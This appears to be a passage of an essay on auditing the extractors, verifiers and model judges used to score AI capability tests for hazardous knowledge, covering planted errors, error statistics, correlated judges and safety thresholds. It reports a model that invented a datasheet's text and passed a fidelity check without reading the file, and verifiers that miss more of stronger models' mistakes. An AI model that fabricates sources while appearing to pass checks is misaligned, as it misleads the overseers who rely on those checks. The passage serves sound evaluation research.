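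Having two people extract the data is worth the expense. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review in which single readers made errors in 15% to more than 40% of the data they extracted from studies. A second reader reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. In that paper's own project, the final review changed about a third of the audited labels that recorded whether a paper shared its data, mostly because the readers had understood the definition differently. An audit of hazardous answers therefore needs written rules on questions like whether to count a dose that an answer gives and then retracts.

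The auditor should count misses, invented identifiers, silent corrections and refusals separately, because a single error rate can hide errors that bias the score. If an extractor misses 15 correct items and silently corrects 15 wrong ones, the errors cancel and the total looks right. With a more accurate model, the extractor would have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct items to miss, so the score would be too low. Refusals need their own count because leaving them out can bias the rate even if every other extraction is perfect, as the earlier example of refused answers showed.

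Rare items make sensitivity hard to measure. If 5% of answers contain the correct registry number, a random sample of 300 includes only about 15 of them. Since sensitivity depends only on answers that contain the item, the tester can label extra answers of this kind without distorting the estimate. These must not come from the answers the extractor has already credited, because that set contains no misses and would make the extractor's sensitivity appear perfect.

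### Planting errors

A random sample may contain too few wrong identifiers to measure how often an extractor corrects them. The tester can insert errors into real answers, such as the swapped digits suggested earlier, and count how often the extractor returns the original number.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested whether 15 systems would transcribe altered ordinary words as written or restore the originals. They changed about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents and turned the pages into images for the systems to transcribe. A correct transcription kept the changes. When they scrambled the inner letters of English words, two traditional character-recognition programs restored none of the originals, while vision-language models restored them at widely varying rates.

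| System | Scrambled words restored to the original |
|---|---|
| Two traditional programs | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.35% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 58.63% |

Tests on clean text would have missed this behaviour. In one model, the error rate on unaltered words also rose to 7.3 times its level on clean pages. The method carries over well to registry numbers in typed text, but the rates don't, because those numbers have no familiar spelling and don't require a model to read an image. The result for Gemini-3-Flash shows that a strong language model doesn't necessarily rewrite what it reads.

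Errors planted to test an extractor should closely resemble the correct text. The researchers examined the inner workings of one model and found that it restored an altered word only if its internal representation of that word stayed close to that of the original. Replacing 58-08-2 with random digits might therefore make an extractor look more faithful than it is, because the extractor may be less likely to correct them.

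An extractor can also pass a comparison with the source without having read the source. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to read electronics datasheets. A formatting constraint had silently disabled its tools, so it never opened the file. It invented the source text and still passed the check. Ye and Lin then wrote a detector that looks only at which tools a model called. It caught all 50 planted faults, but each fault withheld exactly the tools that the detector's rules look for. As with any test that uses planted errors, the result is little evidence about the kinds of error that the testers didn't plant.

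### What no errors in 300 means

If an audit of 300 items finds no invented identifiers, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 300 independent items is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, finding no errors in *n* items gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*).

If an extractor invented 1% of its items, a test with 10,000 extracted items would contain 100 inventions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without an error. Ye and Lin's detector raised no false alarms on 207 sound extractions, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.4%. It also caught all 50 planted faults, but a detector that misses up to 6% of such faults could have done the same.

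The items must also be independent. Three hundred items from 30 long answers provide less information than 300 independent items, because an extractor that misreads one sentence often gets several fields wrong. Counting answers instead of items, or at least reporting both, is safer.

### What 58 studies of checkers found

Gupta and Joshi's survey, *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), covers verifiers that score answers during training, so its error rates are not those of an extractor alone. Three of its findings are relevant to how far a tester can rely on an audit.

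Extraction errors can raise or lower the measured capability, depending on what a checker checks and who built it. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At a true rate of 30%, the formula above gives reported rates of 27% for the rule-based checker and 49% for the language model. Some rule-based checkers are lenient, though, and some models are strict. One trained model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A tester therefore has to measure the direction of error for each extractor and each kind of item.

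Errors also change as the answering model improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) had 15 language models check each other's answers without an answer key. Mistakes by stronger models were harder to detect. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model got stronger. If 30% of answers were correct and the verifier accepted 95% of those, that fall alone would raise the reported rate of correct answers from 51% to 87%.

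Gupta and Joshi consider the shift only a hypothesis for checkers that have an answer key, and a faithful extractor doesn't judge correctness. There is still some reason to expect a shift with extractors, because the recall of rules fell on stronger models' mathematics answers, and a strong model's mistakes may be near misses that an extractor might correct. An audit of extraction from last year's model is therefore weak evidence about extraction errors on this year's.

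Finally, model judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is roughly *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *φ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Here *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

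The sample deliberately included questions on which people disagree, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Extracting a registry number leaves less room for such disagreement. Even so, two language models that both return 58-08-2 may both have corrected the same mistake in the answer, so their agreement can't replace comparing the extracted number with the answer itself.

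### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training studies. Much of it also suits capability tests.

| Theme | What the protocol asks for | Equivalent in a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Identity, version, extraction settings, coverage and output limit, with any separate evaluation grader | The same details for the extractor and the grader |
| Verifier error | False acceptances and rejections, or *J* with an interval, on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training; deliberate attacks; invalid responses | Se and Sp for each model under test; planted errors; refusals |
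| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; final and best versions; variation between runs | Little, as the test trains nothing |
| Evaluation | Several model families; simple baselines; recent benchmarks; results by problem and category | Results for each kind of item |
| Rewards without an answer key | Accuracy against true answers | Accuracy against expert labels |
| Data and release | Audited reference labels; filtered training data; published verdicts and code | Audited labels; code and verdicts, without the hazardous answers |

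Fiedler adds that a report should specify whether a score is raw or corrected, whether the same correction was used for all models, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. If *J* is low or differs between models, the tester should make a weaker claim rather than choose the method that gives the most convenient result.

### Misses and false credit near a safety threshold

Suppose a developer adds safeguards when the reported rate reaches 30%. With the strict parser, this happens when the true rate is about 36%, and with the lenient language-model extractor, when it is about 24%. If a tested model's true rate is between those two values, whether it gets safeguards depends on which extractor the developer uses.

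A miss is probably more dangerous than a false alarm. It can put a capable model below the threshold, leaving little reason to check the result again. The developer may then release the model with weak safeguards, and correcting the score later won't undo any serious harm someone uses it to cause. A false alarm usually leads to closer study, which gives the tester a chance to find the mistake.

False credit also does damage because it overstates a model's capability, which can lead to needless restrictions that stop chemists, doctors and security staff from getting legitimate help. Those restrictions also use up expert time that may be needed to assess a more dangerous model. If tests repeatedly raise alarms that experts dismiss, developers and officials may start to discount all alarms, including correct ones. When an extractor gives nearly every model a high score, the test can no longer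 separate the dangerous models from the rest.

Gupta and Joshi report that, in training, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections when *J* is the same. The harm they describe is that a model learns less. Errors in a safety test have different consequences, so this finding doesn't settle which type is worse there.

The strongest practical argument for tolerating some false credit is that people can remove it by reading the credited answers. In the example with a true rate of 30%, the lenient model credits 355 of 1,000 answers, 70 of them wrongly. Reading those 355 answers can remove all 70 errors, leaving a rate of 28.5%. Reading the answers credited by the strict parser instead gives a rate of 24.0%, because its 60 misses are scattered among the 746 answers that nobody read. Confidence scores like ChemEAGLE's could further reduce the amount of reading.

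Even so, it is better to correct a known bias in the score as well as possible than to leave it in as a safety margin, because the size of that margin would change with every model and extractor. The caution should go into the decision rule, for instance by requiring added safeguards if the top of the corrected interval reaches the threshold. Others can then see how cautious the rule is and argue about it.

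### When readers can't judge the answer

All of these corrections depend on human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume these labels are correct, which may be unrealistic for advanced chemistry or biology.

Labeling some extraction errors takes no expertise, such as when an answer contains 58-80-2 and an extractor returns 58-08-2. But a reader needs to understand the subject to tell whether two names refer to the same compound, or which of two conflicting doses the writer meant. Deciding whether the item is correct may be harder still, particularly when no registry or reference work lists it.

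Mistaken labels can make a good extractor look bad. Suppose 30% of answers contain the correct item, and readers correctly label 90% of those answers and 95% of the rest. Measured against the readers' labels, a perfect extractor would appear to have a sensitivity of 88.5%. If the readers and the extractor tend to make the same mistakes, such as accepting a familiar number without checking it, the extractor will look better than it is.

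*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* addresses a similar problem in epidemiology, where some diseases have no fully reliable test. Combining several imperfect tests can help, but the simplest methods assume that the tests err independently, and the errors of Kohli's judges were not independent.

Statistical correction can't remove the need for experts either. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels required by more than half. This limit may not apply when an extractor only has to copy the answer, since copying takes less skill than answering. When it has to interpret the answer of a more capable model, a test that would need 400 expert labels without the extractor would still need at least 200 with it.
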